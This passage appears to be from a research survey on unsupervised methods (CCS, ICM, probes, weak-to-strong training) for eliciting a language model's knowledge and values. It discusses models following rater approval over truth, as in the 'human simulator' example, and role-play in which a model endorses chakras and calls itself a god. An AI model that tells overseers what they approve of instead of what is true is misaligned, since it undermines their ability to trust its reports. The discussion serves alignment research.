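Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report much larger effects of role-play. They asked the instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. Their summary score is

margin = Σ [s(question, factual answer) − s(question, false answer)],

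where s is the probe's score before it is squeezed into a probability. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers higher overall.

The first probe's output reversed when the conversation included an "opposite day" declaration and a few wrong answers. The probe may have tracked the expected answer instead of the factual one. Later probes were therefore trained on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that the training data included cases where the two answers differed.

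Even these probes reversed during role-play. In one conversation, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for basic science questions stayed positive. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched whenever the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect.

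They also tried CCS, and this is the closest thing to a test of an unsupervised method on a played role. CCS usually scored above chance when there was no conversation, but usually below chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation. Since there were only two possible answers, a score below chance means the probe mostly returned the answers that suited the role. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and "Do you experience qualia?" has no agreed answer, though the questions about chakras are less ambiguous.

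It isn't clear why these results differ so much from those of Sturgeon and colleagues. The choice of claims doesn't seem to explain it, since both studies found that general facts stayed fairly stable, and the aether is as much a part of Darwin's role as chakras are of the other role. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the claims to the model's side made no significant difference. A more promising explanation is that an instruction to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, whereas a replayed conversation presents the false claims as things the model has already said. If so, base models would be most affected by documents whose authors have made several false claims with no sign that they are writing fiction.

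### How many concepts behave like truth

Burns, the CCS paper's lead author, answers the worry about characters by arguing that a model will represent only a few concepts that behave like truth, so a developer could list them all and then identify the model's knowledge. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, says Burns's list has three entries: what people believe, what an aligned superhuman system would say, and what a misaligned one would say.

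Huben expects models to have hundreds of these concepts, because models are good at playing people with different politics and worldviews. The concepts would conflict in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea that there are only a few. They argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

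A long list would not be a serious problem by itself. Choosing one concept out of k takes log₂ k bits, which is 1.6 bits for three concepts and 10 bits for 1,024. In the best case, each correctly labelled disagreement item halves the list, so ten well-chosen items would be enough for 1,024 concepts. It matters more whether anyone can label those items. People can easily find questions that separate truth from the schoolteacher's opinions, but they may have none that separate truth from the view of the best-informed human experts.

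If human opinion and the model's own view were the only two candidates, a developer might try to tell them apart using questions beyond human knowledge. Human opinion on these should be close to 50/50, while the model's view might be confident. But people often hold confident opinions about things they don't know, such as the trend in extreme poverty.

Making the list is also difficult. One way is to find a concept that meets the consistency conditions, then search for another that is uncorrelated with it. Truth and popular belief agree on most ordinary claims, so a search that had found one would tend to skip the other. The search could also return mixtures. If a model stores opinions about health, economics and other subjects along 20 separate directions, reversing any selection of them gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. All of these would treat a claim and its negation consistently,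 but many would match nobody's beliefs.

The two sides may partly be counting different things, since the number of concepts active on a given question could be small, as Burns expects, even if a model can represent very many. A model might be able to compute a medieval monk's opinion of any claim, but doing so wouldn't help with a question about tax law. The correct answer and the typical person's answer would be useful much more often. The Alice prompts don't settle this, because they all mention Alice. The third premise has some support when the text introduces a character, but these experiments don't show a method returning the beliefs of a character the text doesn't suggest.

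Huben acknowledges that a model's knowledge might give a "stronger signal" than the beliefs it simulates, and asks for an experiment to check. Later experiments have had mixed results. Llama's representation of truth stayed the same when it played Darwin, but the probes' results reversed when Gemma talked about chakras.

### Whether a base model has beliefs to recover

Looking for a model's own beliefs assumes that it has some, apart from those of the people it simulates. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" in a less demanding sense, to mean information in the weights that leads to consistently successful predictions. A base model clearly has knowledge of that kind. It is less clear whether it also has a view on learning styles, since it may only represent what different kinds of author would say and how likely each is to be writing.

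One candidate is the information a model needs no matter who is speaking. To predict a story in which a forged letter fools a detective, a model has to track both that the letter is forged and that the detective thinks it is genuine. Psychologists use these false-belief stories to test whether children understand other people's minds. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters each and trained probes on their activations.

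According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these models represented the protagonist's belief separately from the view of a reader who knows everything. Their representation of the reader's view was fairly stable, whereas their representation of the protagonist's belief was sensitive even to changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the models' answers, so the models probably used this information. The difference in stability is some evidence against the third premise, because it suggests that models represent the situation more robustly than any one character's beliefs. But the reader knows what is true in the story, and that can be false in the world, as with dragons in a fantasy novel.

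A developer who wants the truth only needs some concept in the model to match the truth on the disagreement items and the method to return that concept, whether or not the model has beliefs. Huben objects that Burns and colleagues measured accuracy against correct answers rather than against what the model knows, so a method that faithfully recovered a model's mistaken view would score lower. The objection is fair if the aim is to detect lying, but a method meant to label claims correctly should score lower when it returns a mistaken view.

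Much of the evidence that models still represent the truth during role-play comes from instruction-tuned models, in which the assistant persona may provide a default point of view. In the first Alice experiment, T5-FLAN-XXL resisted a single statement of her opinion, but T5-11B, the same model without instruction tuning, did not. If the default persona explains the difference, a character's beliefs should influence base models more than Darwin's influenced Llama. Repeating the historical experiment on the base version of Llama would test this.

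## When the target is values

The claim that people learn better in their preferred style has a correct label, even though most people would get it wrong. "It is wrong to eat meat" may not have one. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, and those who think they do disagree about what the answers are. So a developer who wants to elicit values has to decide which concept to look for before asking whether a method has found it.

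### Five meanings of "the right values"

The target could be what most people say is right, which a survey would measure. It could also be what people approve of when they react to a particular act or reply, which can be different. Nearly everyone says that honesty is right, but someone who has just read out a bad poem may still prefer a flattering review. A developer could also want the morality of one group or persona, such as a church, a profession or a character in a novel. A more ambitious target is what people would endorse on reflection, after learning the facts, hearing the best arguments and having time to think. The target could also be a standard the developer has written down, such as a list of principles for an assistant to follow.

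These concepts agree on most everyday cases. To see where they differ, suppose a developer trains a base model only on English text written before 1780, when slavery was legal in Britain's colonies, and then uses an unsupervised method to elicit what is wrong. One of the claims to label is "It is wrong to own slaves".

| Meaning | How to check a label | Label for "It is wrong to own slaves" |
|---|---|---|
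| What most people say is right | Survey them | Probably false, at least among people who could publish their opinions |
| What people approve of | Record their reactions to particular acts | Probably false, with praise for owners who seemed kind |
| One group's morality | Ask the group | True for Quaker opponents of slavery, false for planters |
| What people would endorse on reflection | No direct check | True |
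| What the developer specified | Read the standard | Depends on the wording, and on who counts as a person |

Almost everyone today would accept only "true". But a panel of respectable reviewers in 1780 might well have marked "true" as the mistake. If people today are wrong about something comparable, a developer who checks labels against present-day opinion won't find out.

### Which view a search for coherence would return

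The method would not necessarily return the majority's view. Text from before 1780 includes arguments against slavery, and also general principles that count against it, such as the rule that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. But many writers accepted that rule and made an exception for enslaved people, and a morality with a systematic exception can still be consistent.

A small calculation shows how ICM, which looks for labels that the model can predict from one another, might choose. Suppose that nine in ten authors accept slavery and one in ten condemns it. There are ten claims about slavery. An accepting author gives each claim the accepting label with probability 0.85, since these authors disagree about details, and a condemning author gives it the condemning label with probability 0.95. (All these numbers are invented.)

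If the prompt contains one claim and no labels, the model should predict the condemning label with probability

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.23,

so a simple prompt returns the majority's view. ICM instead scores each label given the other nine. Nine condemning labels make it almost certain that the author belongs to the minority, and the tenth is then easy to predict.

| Set of labels | Share of authors | Probability of each label, given the other nine | Mutual predictability |
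|---|---|---|---|
| All accepting | 90% | 0.85 | 10 × log 0.85 = −1.63 |
| All condemning | 10% | 0.95 | 10 × log 0.95 = −0.51 |

The condemning labels score higher, although only a tenth of the authors condemn slavery. Once the prompt contains enough labels, a group's size matters very little compared with how uniform its opinions are. This happens to give the right answer here, but it could have given the wrong one if the defenders of slavery had been the more uniform group, which is a real possibility because fanatics are often more predictable than thoughtful people.

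The search might also never reach the condemning labels. ICM typically starts with eight random labels. If four condemn slavery and four accept it, the odds that the author accepts slavery are more than 400 to 1, partly because accepting authors are more common and partly because their opinions are more mixed. The search would then tend to add accepting labels in its early steps.

### Models trained only on historical text

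A modern model playing a historical figure is a poor substitute for the model in the thought experiment, because it has also learned from later writing. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that a modern model did not write in period style even when the prompt contained examples of period prose. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that researchers may need to pretrain on period text to simulate historical perspectives reliably.

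Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Library books make up more than 99% of the text and parliamentary debates 0.36%. Most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so a cutoff of 1780 would leave little to train on. But a model with a cutoff of 1913 has also learned how the argument over slavery ended. The 7.24-billion-parameter model is weak by modern standards. It answered 43% of an easy set of science questions correctly, while a modern base model about half its size answered 77%. If ICM failed on such a model, the reason might just be the model's limited ability.

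Knowledge from after the cutoff also gets into historical models. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. Training a historical model as an assistant adds more of this knowledge when the training relies on feedback from modern models. Base models don't go through that training, so they are better suited to the thought experiment.

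In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgments from Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5. Each model completed the same twelve sentences about contested topics, such as whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paying job when her husband can support the household. The researchers picked these topics from about 420 survey questions, looking for moral issues that mattered in both eras.

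Yakura and colleagues also had 240 people each talk to one of the two models. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their ratings of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. The participants seem to have treated the model's answers as evidence about the period, although the researchers warn that such a model's answers don't establish what people of the time believed.

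Printed text over-represents people who could publish. According to the newsletter post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the characters Talkie produces tend to be well-off and literate, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. A method that recovers the dominant morality of a historical corpus might therefore return the morality of one group, which a developer could easily mistake for what most people thought.

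Two other projects report that historical models reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that reproduces prejudices about gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger one produced a demographic analysis with invented, contradictory figures. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the Galicia prompt named the topic, so they show only that the prejudice can be elicited. But a developer who asks a model whether something is wrong also has to name the topic.

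None of these studies ran CCS or ICM on a historical model. A fairly easy first test could use Talkie's base version and some early opinion polls. In 1936, six years after Talkie's cutoff, Gallup asked Americans about married women's jobs. A researcher could run ICM on such questions and compare its labels with the polls of the time and with present-day answers. Present-day opinion is only a rough stand-in for what people in 1930 would have endorsed on reflection, but the comparison would show whether the method just follows the majority opinion of the model's period.

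### Alignment by default

One optimistic argument is that a trained model will find the right values on its own. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce an AI with human values.

Wentworth starts from the premise that models trained for prediction learn *natural abstractions*. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict whatever they did, and in that sense it would contain their values, but they would be hard to find. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks often represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth explains this by arguing that a natural abstraction summarises the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to anything at the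 other end of the forest, but some more general facts about the tree do. A network with limited capacity therefore predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest.

The next premise is that human values are such an abstraction, or at least a simple part of the abstraction "human". Wentworth gives a 70% chance that predictive models end up with a simple representation of human values. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* similarly argues that people write so much about fairness, betrayal and kindness that a language model could hardly predict text well without these concepts. In later, more cautious comments, Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that values themselves are, since they vary more between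 cultures than the concept of a tree does.

There is now some direct evidence on this premise. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models, half of them base models. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the activations over scenarios that involve it and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios:

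v = mean activation (care scenarios) − mean activation (other scenarios)

The resulting directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Adding a direction to a model's activations shifted its moral judgments in the expected way, so the models probably use this information. Pretraining alone was enough to produce the structure.

This supports the idea that values have simple representations, but there are at least five of them here, and the model need not represent how to weigh one against another. The directions also encode which concern a text raises, not the writer's verdict. A planter and an abolitionist could both write about authority, or about care, and reach opposite conclusions.

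Wentworth's last premise is that training can point to the representation. He gives this a 10–20% chance if the representation exists, so the chance of both is 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate.

### The nearby proxy

The main obstacle to pointing is that any data about what people want is a proxy for their values. For example, if raters compare pairs of responses, a learner that fits the data well enough will follow what the raters approve of even when they are mistaken, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example.

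Wentworth replies that bad data may help. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that human values and the rating process fit them equally well. If pretraining has already given the model a simple representation of human values, the model can do well by using it, which takes less work than learning from scratch how the raters behave. The data must be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how people produced the ratings. Wentworth acknowledges that such data may not exist.

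This reply works only if the rating process is harder for the model to represent than human values are, which seems doubtful for a language model. Its training text is full of reviews, complaints, votes and replies, which directly show what readers approve of. Approval is probably at least as easy for the model to represent as what people would endorse on reflection, and more useful for predicting text. Noisy data would then fit both concepts equally well, and simplicity bias could favour approval.

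Unsupervised elicitation avoids this pressure because there are no ratings to fit, but then only the prompt and the list of claims can specify the target. In a review of Wentworth's post, one commenter suggests saying the words "human values" to a model trained on language and seeing which neurons respond, but doubts that this would work. The commenter also distinguishes the values an ideal philosopher would arrive at after long reflection from "human values" as people use the phrase. The philosopher's values may not be a natural abstraction, since the commenter wouldn't recognise them even after seeing ten examples. The everyday concept is certainly in the training text, but the commenter calls it "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". If that is right, a method that rewards coherence will have to drop some of what people say.

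Another reviewer points out that natural abstractions can reduce the data needed to learn human values, but not to zero. Wentworth himself says that we couldn't be sure whether alignment by default had worked. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that people have selected for looking good, which is the same proxy problem.

### ICM on moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether ICM can draw moral judgments out of four base models. Its first benchmark, Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowd workers' judgments of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did only slightly better than chance when asked directly. For three of the four models, fine-tuning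 on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

They also used ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral frameworks:

| Kind of judgment | Base model | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | About 58% | About 80% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
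| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

These gains show that base models contain a lot of information about what people consider wrong, and that ICM can retrieve it without labels, even though ICM failed on the poems about the sun.

The gains don't show whether ICM found good values or popular ones, because the answer keys record what people think. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of participants' views, not as a standard to follow. If the best values differ from majority opinion on 5% of the claims, a method that returned the best values would score 95%, while one that returned majority opinion would score 100%. In the same way, a crowdsourced benchmark from 1780 would have given a model a higher score for accepting slavery.

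The selection of items makes this even harder to detect. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which too few of them agreed. Excluding these scenarios improves the labels but removes many of the cases on which thoughtful people differ. The two benchmarks also overlap, since Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS.

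The difficulty of the items may explain the low utilitarian scores more simply than the idea that ICM finds everyday morality because it is more salient. In one item, a person spends the afternoon playing hide and seek with a younger brother, and the model has to decide whether it is more pleasant that the brother smiled hugely whenever he was caught or that he was tired enough to nap without whining. That difference is subtle for anyone, and the larger Llama did much better, which suggests that ability matters.

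### Statements about human rights

The rights results from Alizadeh and colleagues are harder to explain by saying that ICM recovers popular prejudice. The test combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "homeless people have the right to defend themselves if accused of a crime". Some claims are reversed, such as the claim that a group is held in slavery, so the correct answer is to deny them. On average, the base models answered 11.97% of the claims incorrectly and the chat models 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM.

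With ICM, errors fell by more than 60% for race and ethnicity, appearance, continent of origin and socioeconomic status. If the most coherent concept in these models had been prejudice against certain groups, we would have expected ICM to strengthen it. The drop in errors is good evidence that ICM doesn't just amplify whatever bias a base model shows when asked directly.

However, the design of the test may have contributed. Each of the 38 statements appears 213 times with only the group changed. A rule that ignores the group needs just 38 labels, while a prejudiced rule needs those labels plus a list of which groups lack which rights. The egalitarian rule's labels are therefore easier to predict from examples, whether or not equality is right. In the 1780 model, the same effect would count against slavery only if the model treated enslaved people as one more group on the list.

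ICM also had the advantage of using its labels for other claims when judging each one, whereas the base and chat models judged every claim separately. Any method that lets a model compare its answers might therefore have produced some of the improvement, including the simple consistency methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested on other tasks.

Another difficulty is that half the wordings are about the rights people have rather than the rights they should have. For example, one statement in the test is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. The Declaration grants them that right but their government does not, so a model that answers "false" could be describing the situation accurately. All the models made fewer errors when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", which suggests that some of the original errors were accurate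 descriptions of this sort. ICM improved results least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, where legal rights vary widely between countries.

The Declaration is one of the most widely published moral documents, so a method that recovers it could have found either what people would endorse on reflection or what they publicly say is right. The result is evidence that private prejudice isn't the most salient concept, but it isn't evidence against officially approved opinion being the most salient.

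### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues trained their chat assistant with a variant of ICM. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels of the quality used for commercial models.

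The two assistants scored about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, perhaps because the human labels were more accurate on those subjects. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat prompts.

The judge was the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus, which presumably reflects human preferences and Anthropic's own standards. So the experiment shows that ICM can produce an assistant that earns about as much approval as one trained in the usual way. This is encouraging if the intended values are what people approve of or what the developer specified, but it provides very little evidence about what people would endorse on reflection. The same limitation applies to a smaller reward model that Alizadeh and colleagues built from ICM's labels for Norm Bank, which reached 71–75% accuracy on new claims, close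 to the result with human labels.

Wen and colleagues propose that people choose the values by writing a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant, and that ICM then label which responses follow each principle. People would also have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. This approach settles which of the five meanings is the target, but a word like "harmless" can still refer to more than one concept. If someone asked the 1780 model which of two replies about a runaway slave was more harmless, it might well prefer the reply that helped the owner, because it counted the loss of a slave as the harm.

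### Leanings inherited from the base model

Even human preference labels don't fully determine a reward model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, by having them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier experiment with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

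To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each answer. If Gemma gives an answer probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The first factor reduces the influence of words that neither model would use. The second is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. In a comparison of two small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting token. The base models also differed in how they ranked words about agency and communion, so the difference existed before any preference training.

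The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs of responses or more, and even that many did not remove the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers. These training runs used small models, but the difference between Llama and Gemma in the scores for "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

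Neither leaning is a moral mistake, but they matter for elicitation because two developers could use the same prompt and method on different base models and get different values. Human preference labels slowly move different base models towards the same target. ICM's labels don't, because they come from the base model itself, so we might expect the leanings to survive mostly intact. Nobody seems to have measured this. The results on Norm Bank don't rule it out, because two models could each match 81% of the crowd's judgments while disagreeing about how to weigh freedom against friendship.

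### Confidence on questions without an agreed answer

A method that gives uncertain answers to contested moral questions could partly protect a developer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school maths problems with political claims about how things ought to be, some typically liberal and some typically conservative. Ideally, a method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and the political claims in between.

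Their measure of relative confidence is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the maths problems, with the two kinds of claim weighted equally. If both have the same average score, this is

V_maths / (V_maths + V_political),

where V is the variance of the scores. A method that spread its scores equally widely on both would get 50%, and the ideal method would get close to 100%. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got less than 60%. At 60%, the scores for maths are only about 1.2 times as spread out as those for politics. Some of these methods were good at maths, ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, so their confidence there was at least partly justified.

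Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. Given this mixture, some methods separated the maths problems from the political claims instead of separating true from false. A developer eliciting values would usually have a more uniform list, with no maths problems for comparison. A confident answer about a contested policy would then look the same as a confident answer about murder.

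A score in the middle would not always be right either. In 1780, "It is wrong to own slaves" was a contested political claim, so a method that met this standard perfectly would have scored it near the middle.

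## Information that could single out the intended concept

If neither coherence nor salience distinguishes the intended concept from its rivals, the developer has to supply other information, though not necessarily a full answer key. One option is to use labels from an easier task, but in tests by Canavan and colleagues, this mostly left the dominant concept in place, as did combining many probes. Other proposals use labels from a less capable model, a few labels for well-chosen claims, or people's guesses about what other people think.

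### Removing distractions by clustering

Cluster normalisation relies on an assumption about distractions, which is that they affect both halves of a contrast pair in much the same way, whereas truth affects them in opposite ways. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes the procedure:

1. For each question, average the activations of the "Yes" text and the "No" text.
2. Sort these averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
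3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from every "Yes" text and the mean of the "No" texts from every "No" text, then rescale.
4. Train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

To see why this helps, consider the difference between the two halves of each pair along one direction. Suppose sentiment contributes +1 or −1 to this difference, while the word "Banana" adds 3 and "Shed" subtracts 3, giving differences of 4, 2, −2 and −4. Their mean is already zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves them unchanged, and their signs indicate the added word. Subtracting each cluster's own mean, which is 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed", leaves +1 and −1 in both clusters, which is the sentiment.

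Averaging the two halves of each pair in the first step keeps the clusters from forming around truth. If truth adds 1 to the correct half and subtracts 1 from the incorrect half, the average is the same whichever half is correct.

With Mistral-7B, the method recovered much of the accuracy that planted distractions had cost:

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation within clusters |
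|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% |

Probes trained with labels did better in both cases, reaching 85% with Alice's opinion. The researchers also tried to repeat the experiment in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies, but ordinary CCS was already accurate on the three models they used. This result weakens the earlier evidence that CCS recovers a character's unstated answers, and it leaves the new method untested on that problem.

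One weakness of the algorithm is that it accepts clusters as small as five pairs. If half of all claims are true, five randomly chosen claims have a one in sixteen chance of all having the same correct answer. If they do, subtracting the cluster's mean would remove the truth signal along with the distraction. Claims that cluster by topic may be even more likely to share an answer. For example, a cluster of famous myths would consist mostly of false claims.

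Cluster normalisation would preserve popular belief for the same reason that it preserves truth. Both favour one half of each pair and count against the other, so they cancel out in the average and the clusters don't form around them. The method can therefore remove the effect of a distracting word, but it can't separate two concepts that both follow this pattern.

### Weak labels and the model's own view

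In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, the small models' labels contained mistakes but still indicated which task the large models should perform. The hope is that the large model identifies the task from these labels and then applies its own better knowledge.

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

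The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the small supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Ordinary training on weak labels rewards the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes. To counteract this, the researchers added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

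L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the claim is true, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

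This is equivalent to training the student on a blended target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor assigns probability 0.9 to the claim that people learn better in their preferred style, and the student's rounded answer is 0. At the start of training, the target is 0.9. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the student learns to reject the claim. From then on, the target stays on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, however confident the weak label is. The supervisor's influence on which concept the student adopts must therefore come mostly from early in training.

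The method also uses some information about the balance of answers, adjusting the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as true. This suits datasets that the researchers had balanced. The adjustment usually made little difference, but it helped a great deal in a few cases.

Across 22 language tasks, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In the example above, that would raise accuracy from 67.5% to about 84%. The extra term slightly reduced performance for smaller students, and it didn't help on every task.

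### Whose mistakes the student copies

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is surprising because every student was trained to match the supervisors' labels, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The confidence term reduced the copying further. In some of the cases where it worked best, the student matched the correct answers more closely than it matched the labels it was trained on.

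This may not carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining mostly teaches a large model to predict what people will say, and doesn't teach it to predict a small model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn that future models may find human errors easy to imitate. In their preliminary tests with different kinds of error, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate, although the confidence term could help even when they were easy to imitate.

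If a student model initially favors the popular answer, the confidence term will strengthen that preference. The term can correct a supervisor's mistakes only where the student initially favors the true answer.

Awano and Suzuki's theory doesn't remove this worry, because it doesn't guarantee that the student gets closer to the true direction than the supervisor's errors allow.

A more direct test would use people as the supervisors. The researchers suggest having third-grade children label data for strong models. Adults answering questions about causes of death would be a good alternative, since they are known to make the same mistakes as each other.

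### Fine-tuning on relevant text

A developer can also try to make the intended concept more salient before looking for it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note that training a model to predict online reviews makes sentiment prominent in its activations, even when the reviews are unlabeled. They tried something similar on their hardest task, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students trained in the ordinary way usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

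Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, including both the preferred and the rejected replies, with no indication of which was which. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Stopping training when the student scored best against the correct labels brought the PGR to about 30–40%, but a developer without those labels couldn't do that.

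Some of the gain may have come from who wrote the replies. People or stronger models had written some of them, so the student could have learned from the text what good replies look like.

The text chosen for elicitation is a hint that the intended concept relates to that material, but most material contains several concepts. Forum posts about health would make popular beliefs about medicine more salient, probably along with the truth. Medical journals would make it easier to separate the truth from popular beliefs, but not from the current opinion of doctors.

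### Finding several concepts and choosing one

Burns proposed listing the few concepts that behave like truth and then picking out the right one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to automate something like this. The method needs labelled examples that fit several concepts, unlabelled examples to which those concepts give different labels, and a few labels at the end to choose among the concepts.

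They illustrate the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could learn the animals or the backgrounds, and a picture of a cow in the desert would show which. Their network has several heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared ones. Training minimises

Σᵢ E(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ),

where E(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled examples. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled ones, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. R discourages a head from giving nearly everything the same label, and the two λs set how much each term counts.

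The penalty on mutual information pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could reverse another's answer on every example while still using the same feature. Mutual information is high in that case too, so the penalty still applies.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on data where a shortcut predicted every training label perfectly:

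| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Diversified heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Negation words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds shown on land. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached only 34.8% on Waterbirds. The method also did better than chance on the joined images of digits and vehicles, where Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied entirely on the digit. These results are good evidence that diversification can find a feature that networks would otherwise miss because of simplicity bias, though most of the tests used images and none involved popular beliefs.

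### How few labels are needed

Suppose that one head follows truth, another follows popular belief, and they disagree on 100 of 1,000 claims. A developer who labels claims at random needs 29 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one on which the heads disagree. But the developer can find those claims by comparing the heads' predictions, and correctly labelling one of them is enough to decide between the heads. In the experiments on bird and face photographs, four labels from the new data gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128.

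Lee and colleagues also prove a more cautious bound for randomly chosen labels. To find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

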